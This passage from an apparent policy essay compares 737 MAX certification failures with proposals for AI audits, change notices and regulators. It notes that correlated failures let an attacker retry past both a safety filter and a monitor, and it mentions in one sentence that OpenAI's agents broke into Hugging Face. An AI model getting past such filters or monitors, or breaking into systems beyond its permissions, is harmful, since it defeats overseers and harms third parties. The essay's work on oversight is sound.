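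| Regulator's approval before release | The single sensor, if the FAA had kept MCAS and understood it | Changes missing from the documents, and later production faults |
| Compulsory notice of design changes | The expansion of MCAS in 2016 | The use of one sensor from the start |
| Protected representatives inside the company | Doubts that an engineer still held but was afraid to report | Doubts that colleagues had already explained away |
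| A second regulator abroad | The FAA's delay in grounding the aircraft | Anything that Boeing had shown to neither regulator |

Boeing's MCAS requirements document included the slow simulator response by 2015. An outside auditor with access to Boeing's internal files could have read it there, but one who saw only what Boeing sent to the FAA could not. Access alone would not have been enough, because the danger became clear only to someone who put several documents together. If an auditor picks 50 of 500 documents at random, the chance of picking any particular one is 10 per cent, but the chance of picking all of three particular ones is about 1 in 1,000. Auditors therefore have to follow a hazard from one document to the next, which takes engineering knowledge.

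Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Boeing's 2012 rating assumed that MCAS could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. Under this rule, the rating would have lapsed when Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and Boeing would have needed a new one.

Auditors would still have needed a standard for how quickly pilots react. If they had used the FAA's standard, they would have approved the design, just as the FAA's draft review after the first crash found no violation. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own criteria, which solves this problem but gives a company more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

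**Approval before release.** The FAA approved the MAX, so the legal power to refuse approval is not enough unless the regulator is willing to use it. Clark and Hadfield cite a 2012 inspector general's investigation that upheld FAA staff's complaints about their managers, who had, for example, overturned a recommendation to remove an administrator of Boeing's ODA unit. Industry can also lobby for laws that weaken the power. AirInsight's *Congress has created a costly international patchwork quilt* (2019), summarising *The New York Times*, reports that Boeing and the rest of the industry lobbied for the 2018 law that limited the FAA's control over delegation. That law came too late to affect MCAS, but a new AI regulator could expect similar lobbying.

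The power to withhold approval did work on the MAX 7, which Boeing could not deliver until it had redesigned the engine ice protection. An evaluator that cannot block a release, like the one in OpenAI's plan, could only have recommended the redesign. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that that plan's requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had enough staff to keep up with them.

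A duty to report design changes like the 2016 MCAS redesign would address the clearest failure of communication on the MAX, provided that the notice reached the right people. The FAA's flight-test staff already knew that MCAS had changed. An AI regulator would also have to decide what counts as a change, which is harder to define for AI than it was for MCAS, where Boeing's engineers could state the change in degrees of stabilizer movement. An AI developer can give an unchanged model new tools, loosen the monitoring around it or let it work longer without supervision, and each of these may matter more than retraining.

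**Protected representatives.** The 2020 Act strengthened protection from retaliation, but that protection does not help when colleagues have talked an engineer out of a doubt. Barkett and colleagues suggest a rule that suits this situation better, under which every safety objection must get a written answer and go to someone outside the project. On the MAX, that person could have checked the mistaken assurance in June 2016 that a faulty sensor would shut MCAS down.

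They also recommend anonymous incident reports, modelled on an existing aviation scheme. Patterns in such reports take months to emerge, but the Lion Air aircraft crashed the morning after its first false activation.

Clark and Hadfield cite medical device auditing as an encouraging example. Since 2017, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States have all accepted the same private auditor's report on a manufacturer's quality management, and officials sit in on some audits to check the auditors. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. Clark and Hadfield argue that a private auditor that captured one government would struggle to capture all five. If each government had a 20 per cent chance of being captured, independently of the others, the chance that all five would be captured is about 0.03 per cent.

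Shared audits are less useful against ignorance, because all five governments would read the same report. European regulators' advice also did not persuade Boeing to submit its analysis of multiple sensor failures. Foreign regulators were more useful in March 2019, when they could ground the MAX without Boeing's documents.

No remedy in the table covers everything, and some depend on others. Notice of a change is of little use if the regulator has no staff to review it, and someone must have the power to act on an auditor's warning. For the MAX, the most useful pair would probably have been notice of the 2016 redesign and an FAA specialist with time to study it. An inspector on the factory floor would have done more to prevent the door plug failure than any of the five remedies.

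### Where aviation and AI differ

Aviation had decades of agreed standards before the MAX. They did not stop MCAS, but they gave the FAA something to hold Boeing to and let investigators identify what had gone wrong. An AI developer often writes the standard and judges its own compliance, which makes relying on the developer more dangerous. Having no old rules is a small advantage for AI. Boeing could defend its assumption about pilots by pointing to FAA guidance, and could keep an outdated alerting system because the 737 was an old design. An AI regulator starting now would have no such guidance or exceptions to honour.

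Failure rates are also much easier to measure in aviation. Airlines fly millions of hours with the same sensors, and engineers can multiply the failure rates of independent ones, as in the earlier two-sensor example. An AI company might combine a filter that misses 1 dangerous request in 1,000 with a monitoring system that also misses 1 in 1,000. If the failures were independent, only 1 request in a million would get through both. But if a wording that gets past the filter also gets past the monitor one time in ten, 1 in 10,000 would get through, a hundred times as many. Unlike a sensor, an attacker can keep trying until the system fails, and 10,000 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

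Direct testing is slow as well. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts that represent real use and produce no failures. Because the tests are so immature, a developer has more room to settle doubtful questions in its own favour, which makes relying on its judgement more dangerous. An outsider's verdict is also less certain for the same reason.

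AI models change faster than aircraft. Boeing expanded MCAS 11 months before the FAA certified the MAX, and the agency's certification engineers still missed it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks. If an audit takes eight weeks and the developer makes an important change every four, the model will have changed twice before the auditor reports. The regulator then depends heavily on the company to say what has changed.

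A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers in hours, while airlines waited 20 months for a repaired MAX. This speed makes some mistakes less harmful, but it does not help once someone has stolen the model, since, as *Certified Safe* points out, having a copy is much like having trained it oneself. It also does not help if a model does harm during training, before release. The FAA's final approval comes before an aircraft carries passengers, but an AI regulator that copied only that step would act too late to prevent harm during training. *Certified Safe* tries to address this by requiring permission before training.

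After an air crash, public investigators such as the NTSB recover the flight recorders and publish a report. AI has no equivalent body. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, outside groups published reports, but they depended on the company for access. Without compulsory inquiries, people may never learn what caused an accident, so a developer can expect to lose less when it makes a mistake. In the example of manufacturers A and B, that lowers *L*, the accident losses a careless firm expects, and makes cutting corners more attractive. Barkett and colleagues add that a very large AI accident might leave nobody able to investigate it or learn from it.

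Boeing had one main rival, while the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five leading AI developers. If each firm has an 80 per cent chance of keeping a voluntary safety promise, the chance that all of a firm's rivals keep it is 80 per cent with one rival and 41 per cent with four. Voluntary restraint is therefore less reliable in AI, because a firm that will keep its promise only if every rival does is more likely to abandon it.

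However, having more competitors can make enforcement easier. Congress was reluctant to let Boeing lose more than 1,000 orders when there was no other American manufacturer of large airliners. A government that blocked one company's AI model could still buy from other companies. An evaluator who works with several developers can also compare their methods and notice when one is unusually lenient.

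Barkett and colleagues mention another difference that favours AI. Its leading companies employ large safety teams and discuss the dangers of their products publicly, far more than Boeing did. This should help, because employees can more easily raise a danger that already has a name. But Boeing's engineers had also identified the right danger, and the company persuaded itself not to act on it.

### Whether only the developers know enough

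Developers can answer most of these proposals by saying that nobody else understands the technology well enough to judge it. Barkett and colleagues accept much of this premise. They write that people learn to evaluate leading AI systems by building them, so the expertise accumulates in the companies "and nowhere else". Aviation regulators have had a similar difficulty, and it was one of the better reasons for delegation.

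"Nowhere else" goes too far. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then fixed them. The testers needed access to the models but did not need to know how to build them.

The MAX also shows that a company can know how a system works without knowing whether it is safe. Boeing knew better than anyone how MCAS moved the stabilizer. But the system's hazard rating depended on how airline crews would react when taken by surprise with several alarms sounding, and pilots and psychologists knew at least as much about that as Boeing did. Similarly, an AI developer understands its model's training best, but it may know less than a biologist about which instructions would help someone make a weapon, or less than a hospital about how tired doctors use a chatbot's advice.

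AI developers also know less about their own products than Boeing did. A Boeing engineer could work out exactly what MCAS would do in response to a given sensor reading. Nobody can do the same for a large AI model, which learns its behaviour from data, and developers often discover what it can do by testing it. That weakens the case for deferring to them, since an outsider with the same access can run many of the same tests. The outsider could still be wrong, and there may be dangers that neither would find.

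AI's small number of leading developers makes the shortage of public experts more manageable. The FAA had to oversee more than 1,600 manufacturers. A regulator that assigned each of five AI developers a team as large as the one that reviewed the repaired MCAS would need about 200 people. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with so few companies, a government assessor could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from nothing. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors because governments cannot match the companies' salaries. A government could pay 200 specialists far above its normal rates for a small fraction of what the companies spend on computers, but it would have to do so before an accident made the expense easy to defend.
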